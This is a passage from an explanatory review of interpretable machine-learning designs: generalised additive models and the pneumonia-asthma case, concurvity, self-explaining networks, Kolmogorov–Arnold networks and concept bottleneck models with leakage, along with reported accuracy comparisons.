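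A less accurate system that learned explicit rules found that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. A model that used this pattern to decide who could stay at home would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive. The neural networks had presumably learned it too. The researchers knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, but they could not tell what similar patterns it contained, so they chose logistic regression.

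Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on 14,199 patients from the project, with 46 inputs and ten pairwise terms. The curves again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the earlier project had missed. A user can delete or redraw such a curve. The strange shape of the heart-rate curve led the researchers to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the records gave every normal rate as zero. The model's readability did not reduce its accuracy. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.849 for ordinary boosted trees and 0.846 for a random forest, another method that combines many trees. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 talk to the American science society AAAS, Caruana said he believed the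 old neural network had also learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, without anyone knowing.

This is the best evidence that readable curves can expose a harmful pattern. Accuracy tests could not have found it, because the test patients had received the same special care as the training patients. But the discovery required medical knowledge, because nothing in the graph marks the asthma curve as dangerous. Caruana (2022) notes in lecture slides that the unrepaired model is correct for a health insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under existing care, and needs repair only before it guides treatment. Deleting the asthma curve may leave part of the pattern in place, because related inputs such as wheezing can carry some of the same information. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves reflect correlations and that retraining the model with more or fewer inputs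 would change them.

### Curves that the data do not determine

Suppose the second column of a table is a copy of the first. The models 3·x₁ and 13·x₁ − 10·x₂ give the same output for every row. If both inputs are 2, for example, both models give 6. Yet the first model's graphs show x₂ having no effect, while the second's show it lowering the output steeply. Each set of graphs describes its model exactly, and more data of this kind cannot distinguish the models. That would require changing x₁ while holding x₂ fixed, which produces a combination that never occurs in training. In Guide Labs' terms, both models satisfy nativeness and agreement, but the interventions that would distinguish them fail the validity condition.

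Statisticians call the general problem concurvity. It occurs when a set of curves, not all of them zero, adds up to a constant on the data. Adding those curves to a fitted model and adjusting the bias leaves its predictions on that data unchanged. An ordinary check for correlated columns can miss concurvity. For example, if x₁ is distributed symmetrically around zero and x₂ = |x₁|, their correlation is zero, but the curves |x₁| and −x₂ always add up to zero.

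In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) added a penalty to the training loss to reduce concurvity. The penalty is the average absolute correlation between fᵢ(xᵢ) and fⱼ(xⱼ) over all pairs of inputs. If every correlation is zero, concurvity cannot occur. They tested the penalty by training neural additive models on California house prices from 60 random starting points. Without it, the contributions of a district's population and its number of households largely cancelled each other out. The penalty made both contributions small and the importance of each input more consistent between training runs, but it raised the average error by about 10 per cent, from 0.58 to 0.64.

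The penalty makes the curves more consistent, but not necessarily correct. In an artificial test, Siems and colleagues set the output equal to x₁ and made x₂ an exact copy of x₁. The penalised model relied on one of the two columns, which was as likely to be x₂ as x₁. When the correlation was 0.9 instead of 1, the model relied on x₁ more often.

The training algorithm also affects the curves. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared nine ways of fitting additive models on ten datasets. The average AUCs of four leading methods were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Yet on the Florida records behind the COMPAS debate, a spline model's curves showed a strong effect of race on the predicted risk of reoffending, while a boosted model's showed almost none. Both models had AUCs between 74.2 and 74.5 per cent.

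That boosted model picks the most useful input at each training step, so it tends to assign an effect to the strongest of several correlated inputs and leave the curves for the others flat. A flat curve for race does not show that race plays no part, because other inputs may stand in for it. This is the reverse of the mistake that Rudin attributed to ProPublica. Models that use few inputs can also predict poorly for small groups. On census data about income, the boosted model's loss was 5 per cent higher overall than that of a version that cycles through all the inputs, but 19 per cent higher for the smallest racial category, which had 271 people.

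Chang and colleagues tested which methods recover the correct curves by generating new labels for real patients from fitted additive models, whose curves they knew. Each method tended to do best on labels generated by its own kind of model. The tree-based methods drew an abrupt jump at a systolic blood pressure of 225 even when the correct curve was smooth. This false jump would convince a reader who knew that risk in the real data dips near 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds.

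These results complicate Rudin's argument from the Rashomon set, because a large set of about equally accurate models may contain several readable ones with contradictory curves.

### Moving an interaction into the curves

Pairwise terms add another ambiguity. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with two yes-or-no inputs. Suppose the output should be 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. All three models in this table compute exactly that.

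| Model | Constant | Each single-input curve, at 0 and at 1 | Pairwise term: both 0, inputs differ, both 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| B | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, −1, −1 |
| C | 0.25 | −0.25, +0.25 | +0.25, −0.25, +0.25 |

When both inputs are 1, model A gives 0 + 0 + 0 + 1, model B gives 0 + 1 + 1 − 1, and model C gives 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25. A reader of model A would conclude that neither input matters by itself, while a reader of model B would conclude that each has a strong effect of its own.

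Lengerich and colleagues recommend model C, which they call the purified form. Their algorithm subtracts the average of each row and column of the pairwise table from that row or column and adds it to the matching single-input curve. It then moves the average of each curve into the constant, and repeats these steps until every average is zero, so the pairwise term contains only what the single-input curves cannot express. On the California housing data, an unpurified heat map of latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this error without changing any prediction.

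The averages depend on how common each combination of inputs is, and different reasonable estimates of these frequencies gave noticeably different curves on the COMPAS records and on hospital data. The method guarantees a unique answer only when no input is fully determined by the others, so it does not solve the copied-column problem.

Even a unique heat map may be too irregular to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that pairwise terms in existing models have such jagged contours that practitioners cannot check them against what they know. He restricts each pairwise term to a single smooth hump whose sides may slope differently. On six datasets, the restricted model was as accurate as additive models without pairwise terms and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted pairwise terms.

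### Accuracy on tables of data

Agarwal and colleagues compared their neural additive models with other interpretable models and with opaque ones on four tasks. The opaque models included boosted trees built with XGBoost, a widely used program, and these trees could combine inputs freely.

| Model | Deaths in intensive care (AUC) | Card fraud (AUC) | California house prices (error) | Credit scores (error) |
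|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Neural additive model | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

The additive models nearly match the opaque ones on fraud and fall furthest behind on house prices, where their error is about 14 per cent higher than the ordinary network's. Location probably explains much of that gap. The longitude curve jumps near Los Angeles, but without a pairwise term the model applies the same jump to every district at that longitude, regardless of latitude.

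*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025), the broadest recent comparison, reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found no consistent winner. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets with more rows or more inputs, though this advantage narrowed over time. Most of the datasets were small, with medians of 1,400 rows and seven inputs, and 70 per cent of the comparisons that reported the network's depth used a single hidden layer. The review is therefore evidence that additive models can compete with shallow networks on small datasets, but weak evidence about how they compare with stronger models.

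*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that boosted trees generally outperform deep networks on tabular data, but describes additive models as still competitive, particularly on small datasets. *TabArena* (2025), a continually updated benchmark, includes both additive models and boosted trees. On Bioresponse, a dataset about the biological effects of molecules, the explainable boosting machine reached an AUC of 0.866 after tuning and averaging over several models, better than two plain neural networks (0.860 and 0.863) but worse than XGBoost (0.876). On hospital records of diabetic patients, with default settings, it scored 0.659, against 0.662 for XGBoost and 0.671 for CatBoost, another boosted-tree program.

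Additive models can also match opaque ones on a large tabular dataset, but they become harder to read. Caruana and colleagues predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using nearly 200,000 training patients and 3,956 inputs. Their model's AUC was 0.783, about the same as that of ordinary boosted trees. But it had more than 4,000 terms, so they explained it one patient at a time, listing the six terms that most raised each patient's risk. They had inspected all 56 terms of their pneumonia model in advance, but this model was too large for that.

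*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of open problems in the field, identifies two further limits of additive models. They typically handle only a few interactions, all between two inputs, and they do not extend naturally to tasks with many classes.

### Pixels and words

Photographs and text are much harder for an additive model because a single pixel or word means little without its neighbours. In an image of two pixels, each black (0) or white (1), an edge detector should give a high score when the pixels differ. Ignoring the bias, an additive model gives the two edge images scores of f₁(0) + f₂(1) and f₁(1) + f₂(0), and the two plain images scores of f₁(0) + f₂(0) and f₁(1) + f₂(1). Both pairs contain the same four numbers, so edge and plain images get the same average score whatever the curves f₁ and f₂ look like.

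The same arithmetic applies to language. If each word adds a fixed amount, the scores for "good" and "not bad" must add up to the same total as the scores for "bad" and "not good", so no additive model can make the first two positive and the last two negative.

A pairwise term would solve both examples, but an image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and recognising a dog requires combining more than two pixels at a time. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks instead stack one-variable curves in layers, so later curves no longer act on named inputs. A network can also compute more meaningful inputs first and then add up their effects.

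### Self-explaining networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, took that second option. Their design keeps the form of a weighted sum but lets networks compute both the inputs and the weights:

f(x) = θ₁(x)·h₁(x) + θ₂(x)·h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)·hₖ(x)

Each h is the score for a concept, such as the presence of a diagonal stroke in a handwritten digit, and each θ is the weight of that concept for this input. If a stroke has h = 0.8 and θ = 2, it contributes 1.6. When no expert has supplied the concepts, the network learns them. One term in the loss penalizes errors when a decoder rebuilds the image from the concept scores, and another pushes most scores toward zero. The user sees each concept as the few training images that activate it most strongly.

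In a linear model, a weight indicates how much the output will change if the input changes, but this may not hold when the weight itself depends on the input. For example, a model with a single concept h(x) = x and weight θ(x) = x computes f(x) = x². At x = 3 the weight is 3, which suggests that raising x by 0.1 will raise the output by 0.3. The output instead rises from 9 to 9.61, about twice as much, because the weight changes too.

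The stability penalty addresses this problem. During training it compares the true slope of the output with the slope that would result if the weights stayed fixed:

penalty = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

Here ∇f(x) lists how fast the output changes with each raw input, and Jₕ(x) lists how fast each concept changes with those inputs. In the example, the true slope at x = 3 is 6 and the weight is 3, so the penalty is 3. A low penalty means the network behaves almost like a linear model for small changes around each input.

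The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly in small tests. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.1 per cent without it to 98.7 per cent at the strongest setting. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network reached 78.6 per cent, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider normal for its size. They left larger images and language to future work.

Without the penalty, the weighted sum does not really restrict the network. For any network F, if the concept h₁(x) is never zero, a designer could set θ₁(x) to F(x)/h₁(x) and every other weight to zero. The sum would then equal F(x), and the explanation would attribute the whole answer to the first concept. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge this, writing that a model with unconstrained weights is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep network.

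The penalty restores only part of what is lost. Near almost any input, an ordinary ReLU network without bias terms computes a weighted sum of the input features. If h(x) = x and θ(x) is the list of weights in that local sum, the penalty is zero, even though the network can be enormous and use a different sum in each of very many small regions. The weights are reliable for small changes near one input but give no overview of the model. Because a self-explaining network produces new weights for every patient, it lacks the kind of overview that an additive model's curves provide, which can reveal the asthma pattern before the first patient arrives.

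The explanation also doesn't cover how the network chose those weights. In all of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's experiments, the network computing θ was more complex than the one computing h, so most of the capacity was in the part that a user does not read. Ji and colleagues describe other restrictions on the weights, such as requiring them to be non-negative and sum to 1, or allowing only a few to be nonzero. These restrictions make the list of weights tidier, but a large network still computes it.

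The penalty limits how fast θ changes relative to the concepts h, but nothing limits how fast h changes relative to the image. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, exploited this by searching for small changes to images of digits that would alter the concepts but not the answer. They found such changes for both a self-explaining network and an early prototype network. In one case, the network still classified a 9 correctly while its concept scores closely resembled those of a 2.

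## Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network stacks additive models in layers, so the sums from one layer become the inputs to the next layer's curves. The extra layers let it combine inputs in ways that a single additive model cannot. The design is named after a theorem from the 1950s, which seems to imply that curves and addition are enough to compute anything.

### The theorem and the dispute over its relevance

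David Hilbert conjectured that some continuous functions of three variables could not be built up from functions of two. Vladimir Arnold refuted this in the 1950s, and in 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov proved a more general result. Take any continuous function f of n inputs, each between 0 and 1, and let m = 2n + 1. There are one-variable functions, written φ and Φ, for which

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Φ₁(s₁) + Φ₂(s₂) + … + Φₘ(sₘ)

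where sⱼ = φⱼ₁(x₁) + φⱼ₂(x₂) + … + φⱼₙ(xₙ)

With two inputs, there are ten inner functions φ and five outer functions Φ. The equality is exact, and the only operation that combines inputs is addition.

Robert Hecht-Nielsen suggested in 1987 that the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem could help explain neural networks with several layers. Girosi and Poggio (1989), in *Representation Properties of Networks*, called the theorem irrelevant for two reasons. Its inner functions are extremely irregular, with fractal graphs that show new steps at every magnification. Its outer functions depend on the function being represented in a way that no fixed formula with adjustable numbers can express, so training has nothing to adjust.

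Kurková (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, answered both objections by asking for a close approximation instead of an exact equality. Kolmogorov's inner functions are limits of finer and finer staircases, and a network can use one of these staircases instead of the limit. Adding one staircase per input gives a sum that is nearly constant on each small box of a grid, and an outer function can then assign each box the right value of f. This fails in the gaps between boxes, where the staircases climb, so for n inputs the construction uses 2n + 1 shifted grids. Any point falls into the gaps of at most n grids and is inside a box in most of them. A network with four layers can therefore approximate any continuous function, although other mathematicians had already shown by less direct methods that three layers are enough.

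Kurková's reply shows that the theorem is still relevant to what networks can compute, but it gives little reason to expect those networks to be readable. In Kolmogorov's construction, the inner functions are the same for every target function f with the same number of inputs. They label locations in the input space, so plotting them would reveal nothing about the task.

### A spline on every connection

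Liu, Wang and colleagues revived the idea in *KAN* (2024) by departing from the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem. They acknowledge that a network with the exact shape given by the theorem is too limited when its curves are smooth, so they allow any number of layers and nodes. They know of no version of the theorem that covers these deeper networks, and rely instead on the expectation that most functions in science are smooth and combine only a few variables at a time.

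In Liu and colleagues' design, each connection has its own learned curve in place of a weight, and each node only adds the results. The curve is a fixed smooth function plus a spline, which is a weighted sum of overlapping bumps. Each bump covers a short stretch of the input range, so changing its weight reshapes the curve only there. Dividing the range into more intervals lets the curve capture finer detail. If the target has a smooth representation that fits the network's shape, the error can fall in proportion to 1/G⁴, where G is the number of intervals, so doubling G cuts the error to a sixteenth.

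"KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks" uses the function exp(sin(πx) + y²) as its main example. A network with two inputs, one hidden node and one output can compute it with three curves. A sine curve is applied to x and a parabola to y, the hidden node adds the results, and an exponential curve turns the sum into the output.

| x | y | Curve for x | Curve for y | Sum at hidden node | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
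| −0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.72 |
| −0.5 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7.39 |

Moving x from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the output by 2.35 when y is 0 and by 6.39 when y is 1. In a single-layer additive model, the increase would be the same for both values of y.

A scientist with only the data does not know that one hidden node is enough. Liu and colleagues therefore start with five, which gives the network 15 curves, and proceed in four steps.

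1. Sparsify: the training loss includes a penalty on the average size of each curve's output and another that favours a few large curves over many small ones. Four of the five hidden nodes become useless.
2. Prune: the software deletes every hidden node whose incoming or outgoing curves are all close to zero. Three curves remain.
3. Name: the user recognises a sine, a parabola and an exponential, or asks the software for suggestions. The software replaces each curve with c·f(ax + b) + d, where f is the named function, and fits the four constants.
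4. Retrain: training adjusts only those constants. The error falls to the limit of the computer's precision, and the software prints 1.0·exp(1.0y² + 1.0·sin(3.14x)).

*SW-KAN* (2026) repeats the common claim that these networks are "interpretable in a mathematically meaningful sense rather than merely post-hoc explainable". This is true of the curves, which the network uses to compute its output. A formula fitted to those curves is a post-hoc explanation of the spline network. It becomes the model's computation only if the user replaces the curves with the formula's functions and uses the resulting network from then on.

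### Knots and trapped electrons

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a knot theory problem that DeepMind had already studied with an ordinary network. The task is to predict a knot's signature, a whole number that stays the same however the knot is deformed, from 17 other properties. The spline network reached 81.6 per cent accuracy with about 200 adjustable parameters, while DeepMind's reached 78.0 per cent with about 300,000. Liu and colleagues add that a laboratory at Georgia Tech soon reached 80 per cent using an ordinary network with only 60 parameters. The reduction in size therefore owes little to the spline design.

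They then looked for a formula based on three geometric measurements of the knot, λ, μᵣ and μᵢ.

| Formula for the signature | How it arose | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| λμᵣ / (μᵣ² + μᵢ²) | Mathematicians, guided by DeepMind's network | 83.1% |
| Nested sines, tangents, arctangents and exponentials with over 20 constants | Automatic naming of the curves | 84.0% |
| 4.76λμᵣ / (3.09μᵢ + 6.05μᵣ² + 3.54μᵢ²) | Liu and colleagues required a ratio of polynomials | 82.8% |
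| A ratio of two quadratic expressions in μᵣ and λ | They trained two networks and divided one by the other | 77.8% |

The automatic formula is the most accurate and the hardest to understand. The network produced something like the mathematicians' formula only after Liu and colleagues specified the formula's general form. In a separate experiment, they trained 200 networks to find any relation among the 18 quantities. The networks found three relations, all of them known and one true by definition, and Liu and colleagues write that they "have not discovered anything new yet".

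The physics examples concern mobility edges, the boundaries between conditions in which an electron can spread through a material and conditions in which it stays trapped. For one theoretical material, the correct boundary is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0, where E is the electron's energy and α and λ describe the material. After seeing that most of the curves looked straight or quadratic, the user allowed only those two kinds. The resulting formula classified 99.0 per cent of cases correctly:

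1.52E² + 21.06αE + 0.66E + 3.55α² + 0.91α + 45.13λ − 54.45 = 0

Liu and colleagues suggest the user could cross out small terms and round the rest to get close to the true answer. Dividing by 21.06 and keeping the three largest terms gives αE + 2.14λ − 2.59. Rounding gives αE + 2λ − 3, but the constant is wrong, and the user would need to fit it again.

For a more complicated material, automatic naming produced another long expression of nested functions, with 97.1 per cent accuracy. When a user guessed that one of the curves was a hyperbolic cosine, as in the true formula, the resulting expression was shorter and about as accurate, but still incorrect. Liu and colleagues describe these cases as collaboration between a person and a network, with an imaginary doctoral student making the choices. This description is fair, but they knew the correct formula in advance, which a scientist facing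 an unsolved problem would not.

### Accuracy and speed

Liu and colleagues reported that Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) had lower errors than ordinary networks of the same size on 15 special functions from mathematics and physics, and about equal errors on a set of textbook physics equations. In *KAN or MLP*, Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) compared the two designs more broadly, matching them either by the number of adjustable numbers or by the number of arithmetic operations. The choice matters because splines take a lot of computation. By Yu and colleagues' formulas, a connection with a cubic spline on three intervals has 9 adjustable numbers and needs 204 operations, while an ordinary connection has one adjustable number and needs two operations.

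| Task | Datasets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General machine learning | 8 | Ordinary network better on 6, spline network on 1, about equal on 1 |
| Images | 8 | Ordinary network better on all |
| Audio | 2 | Ordinary network better on both |
| Text | 2 | Ordinary network better on 1, no consistent winner on the other |
| Fitting formulas | 8 | Spline network better on 7 at equal size, about equal overall at equal computation |

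Yu and colleagues then gave ordinary networks learned splines in place of their fixed nonlinear functions. These modified networks matched or beat the Kolmogorov–Arnold networks on every formula. On two general datasets, giving every connection its own spline made little difference compared with sharing one spline among all the connections from the same input. The advantage on formulas therefore seems to come from learned curves in general. Giving each connection a separate curve, the feature that is supposed to make the network readable, adds little accuracy.

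Liu and colleagues found that a spline network could learn five peaks of a curve one after another without forgetting the earlier ones, because each spline bump affects only a small part of the curve. Yu and colleagues tested whether this held when networks learned to recognise handwritten digits in three batches. The spline networks ended with zero accuracy on the first two batches, while ordinary networks kept at least 50 per cent accuracy on both.

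Some later results are more favourable. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) found higher test accuracy for the spline design on 9 of 12 structured datasets. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the ordinary network was slightly but consistently more accurate, but the best spline network was much smaller and trained significantly faster.

*Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) helps explain why published comparisons disagree. It used a spline network and an ordinary network to search for the lowest energy of a physical system. The spline network clearly beat the ordinary network with default settings, but the gap shrank to less than a ninth of its original size when the ordinary network had a better nonlinear function and learning rate. Which one did better then depended on whether both were trained for the same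 number of passes or the same number of seconds. Spline networks with about 400 to 10,000 adjustable numbers were still more efficient for their size, and the study recommends them as the safer default for that problem.

Liu and colleagues said that Kolmogorov–Arnold networks took about ten times as long to train with their original software as ordinary networks of equal size, which they considered an engineering problem. Better code has since reduced the gap.

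### Different formulas from the same data

A scientist who trains the network twice on the same data would want the same formula both times. Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026) found in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* that the standard automatic method often produces different formulas. The method compares each learned curve with a library of functions and picks the closest match. Over a short range, a shallow arc could be part of a parabola, a sine or an exponential, so a tiny difference in training can change the choice. A wrong choice early in the network then distorts the inputs to later curves.

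The alternative method tries each candidate function inside the network, briefly retrains the whole network, and keeps the candidate that gives the lowest overall error. It was compared with the standard method on ten physics equations, using a library of 25 functions. On one equation, the standard method's squared error over three random seeds averaged 1,310, with a standard deviation of 2,210, while the new method's averaged 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.39. On another, tested across different network widths and training settings, the new method reduced the median error from 9.49 to 0.02. Versions of the new method had the lowest median error on seven of the ten equations. On the other three, the standard method gave the best results when applied to a network with a different kind of bump.

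Sovrano and colleagues varied seeds and settings but not the amount of noise in the data, so their results do not show how well either method would recover a formula from noisy measurements. The new method is also slow, because trying 25 functions for 100 training steps each takes 2,500 steps per curve.

Even perfect training would not always determine a unique set of curves, because different curves can produce the same outputs. In the example above, doubling the sine and the parabola and replacing exp(u) with exp(u/2) leaves every output unchanged. *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression Estimators* (2025) proves that a standard remedy, shifting the curves so that each averages zero, does not rule out such rescaling.

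A reader can still recognize a sine after its scale changes, but networks with several hidden nodes have a more serious ambiguity. If two hidden nodes both lead to the output through straight lines, training can put x² in either node or split it between them. It can even add sin(x) to one and subtract it from the other. Each choice would change the curves without changing the output. Correlated inputs cause a similar problem in additive models, but in Kolmogorov–Arnold networks it arises even when the inputs are unrelated.

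Two networks can reach the same result by different methods. Liu and colleagues trained a network that multiplied x and y using 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²). The network they designed by hand for the same task used xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. A later version of their software, KAN 2.0, includes nodes that multiply their inputs, so a network can represent a product directly.

### Millions of curves

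Two layers of 4,096 nodes each have 4,096² connections between them, or about 16.8 million, each with its own curve. Looking at each curve for one second would take 194 days.

The curves in later layers also lose their individual meaning. The exponential in Liu and colleagues' example is readable because its input is sin(πx) + y², which a person can keep in mind. In the wide network, the input to each later curve is a sum of 4,096 other curves' values. The curve's graph is still exact, and removing the curve changes the next node's total by the amount the graph shows. In Guide Labs' terms, the curves satisfy nativeness and agreement, but the interpretation condition can't be tested because each curve's input is a quantity without a name.

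*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, notes that nobody has yet convincingly demonstrated the design at the scale of large language models. Alves and Vicente (2026) made the most detailed small-scale attempt in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*. They trained a language model with about 10 million parameters on conversations with an imaginary fish. They used splines in its six feed-forward layers, which process each token's hidden state separately, and kept ordinary attention layers, which move information between tokens. Software could plot and measure all 884,736 spline curves, but 87.8 per cent were clearly nonlinear and only 0.4 per cent were inactive, which means that few could be dismissed without closer inspection.

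Alves and Vicente then took the 50 most active curves in each layer and checked how many closely matched one of six simple functions, such as a cubic or a sigmoid. They repeated this for models with finer splines.

| Spline intervals | Loss on new text | Active curves matching a simple function |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.288 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.312 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 0.371 | 13.3% |

A spline with two intervals cannot bend much, so it often resembles a simple function whatever the network has learned. Even in an untrained network, about 63 per cent of the most active curves passed the test for this resemblance. Training raises that share. The coarse splines also had the lowest loss, so there was no reason to prefer the finer, less readable ones. However, a curve's resemblance to a cubic over the observed range does not show what its input represents, and Alves and Vicente warn against treating such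 matches as laws.

Their measurements were useful for choosing which curves to delete. Deleting the least active 20 to 25 per cent of curves raised the loss by less than 0.005, while deleting curves at random did much more damage. But a good method for removing neurons from an ordinary network worked about as well.

The spline model was slightly less accurate than an ordinary one, with a loss of 0.288 against 0.277, and took about twice as long to generate text. On BLiMP, a test of whether a model assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, models with a separate curve for every connection scored about 59 per cent, roughly four points below ordinary models. Alves and Vicente also trained a model the size of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, with a tiny neural network instead of a spline on each connection. Its perplexity, a measure of error in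 predicting text, was 20.96, against 16.58 for an ordinary model of equal size. This was a single run of one variant, so the result does not rule out better designs.

### The Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer*, made the design practical at larger sizes by no longer giving every connection its own function. *KanAdapter* (2026), which applies their method to speech models, lists three obstacles that the method removes: splines run inefficiently on graphics processors, a separate function for every connection requires too much computation, and the usual starting values make deep networks unstable. Yang and Wang replaced splines with rational functions, which are ratios of two polynomials, and chose starting values that keep signals at a steady size from layer to layer.

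Their most important change for readability is to divide a layer's inputs into groups and pass every input in a group through the same curve. Each connection then multiplies the result by an ordinary weight. With 4,096 inputs in eight groups, for example, each curve applies to 512 inputs, and the layer has eight curves instead of 16.8 million.

Eight curves are easy to inspect, but they reveal very little because the layer still has 16.8 million weights that determine how its inputs combine. The curves show only which nonlinear function each group uses, much as a diagram of an ordinary network might include the label "ReLU". *Pushing the Performance of Synthetic Speech Detection with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) notes that such a layer can directly load the weights of an ordinary network's linear layer. Liu and colleagues had already described grouped functions as a middle ground between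 their design, where every function is different, and ordinary networks, where all are the same.

Yang and Wang report that models using this compromise consistently outperform standard transformers of different sizes in image recognition, object detection and image segmentation. Alves and Vicente found no consistent benefit for language. Over ten training runs, their small model with grouped rational functions averaged 63.1 per cent on BLiMP, against 62.4 per cent for the ordinary model, but the ordinary model did better on a supplementary set of sentences. At 286 million parameters, the grouped version was still behind an ordinary network after additional training.

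## Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has a middle layer in which each entry stands for a concept people chose in advance, such as "bone spur" or "black wing". The network scores these concepts from the image and then computes its answer from the scores alone. In a deep Kolmogorov–Arnold network, by contrast, most curves act on sums that nobody has named.

Researchers tried the idea on faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary networks soon overtook it in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it with a method for converting almost any image classifier. The method resizes one layer to have one neuron per concept and adds a loss term that penalises differences between each neuron's output and a human label. The training images therefore need concept labels as well as answers, but new images need neither.

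### Training and correcting the concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, a concept predictor, mostly an ordinary backbone, turns the image into concept scores, and a label predictor turns those scores into an answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts.

- Independent training teaches the label predictor from the true concept labels, so it meets the concept predictor's mistakes only when the finished model is in use.
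- Sequential training finishes the concept predictor first and then teaches the label predictor from its scores.
- Joint training adjusts both parts together to minimise the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. A small λ lets the network distort the concepts if that improves the answer.

One task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 on 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists use for grading, such as a narrowed joint space. The other was to name the species in the CUB-200 bird photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. In the table, the ordinary network's concept error comes from probes of its hidden states.

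| Training | X-ray grade, root mean square error | Bird species, accuracy | Bird concepts, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 75.7% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 80.1% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 82.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, where the sequential model matched the ordinary network while using about a quarter of the training data. On birds, accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than six with the other two methods. The bottleneck also helped when backgrounds were misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The joint model's accuracy was 52 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the ordinary network.

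A user can also correct the model's concept scores while it is in use. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur, she can overwrite that score, and the label predictor recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by replacing predicted concept scores with the true labels. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, since its label predictor had trained on true values. Corrections slightly increased the error of a joint model with λ = 0.01, whose concepts had drifted from their labels. Koh and colleagues note that their bird results are optimistic, because a real expert would make mistakes.

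### Leakage

Suppose a classifier gives the concept "striped" a score of 0.9 for tigers and 0.8 for zebras. Both scores round to yes, so a yes-or-no reading of the concept does not distinguish the two animals. But if the label predictor computes the logit for "tiger" as 100 × striped − 85, tigers get 5 and zebras get −5. The weight of 100 turns a gap of 0.1 into a gap of 10 logits, and the probability of "tiger" is 99.3 per cent for tigers and 0.7 per cent for zebras. A user who reads "striped: yes" in both cases cannot tell why the predictions differ.

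Leakage occurs when a model's concepts carry information about the input beyond what they are meant to represent. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) attributes it to training, which often adds this information because it improves the model's answer. The information may concern the answer itself or another concept.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by shrinking the X-ray bottleneck to a single concept. If the neuron encoded only that concept, the model could do little better than a predictor given the concept's true value. That predictor's error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint model's error was between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 it reached with all ten concepts, so one neuron was carrying most of the network's information about the grade. Independent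 and sequential models did about as well as the predictor given the true value, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only safe choice.

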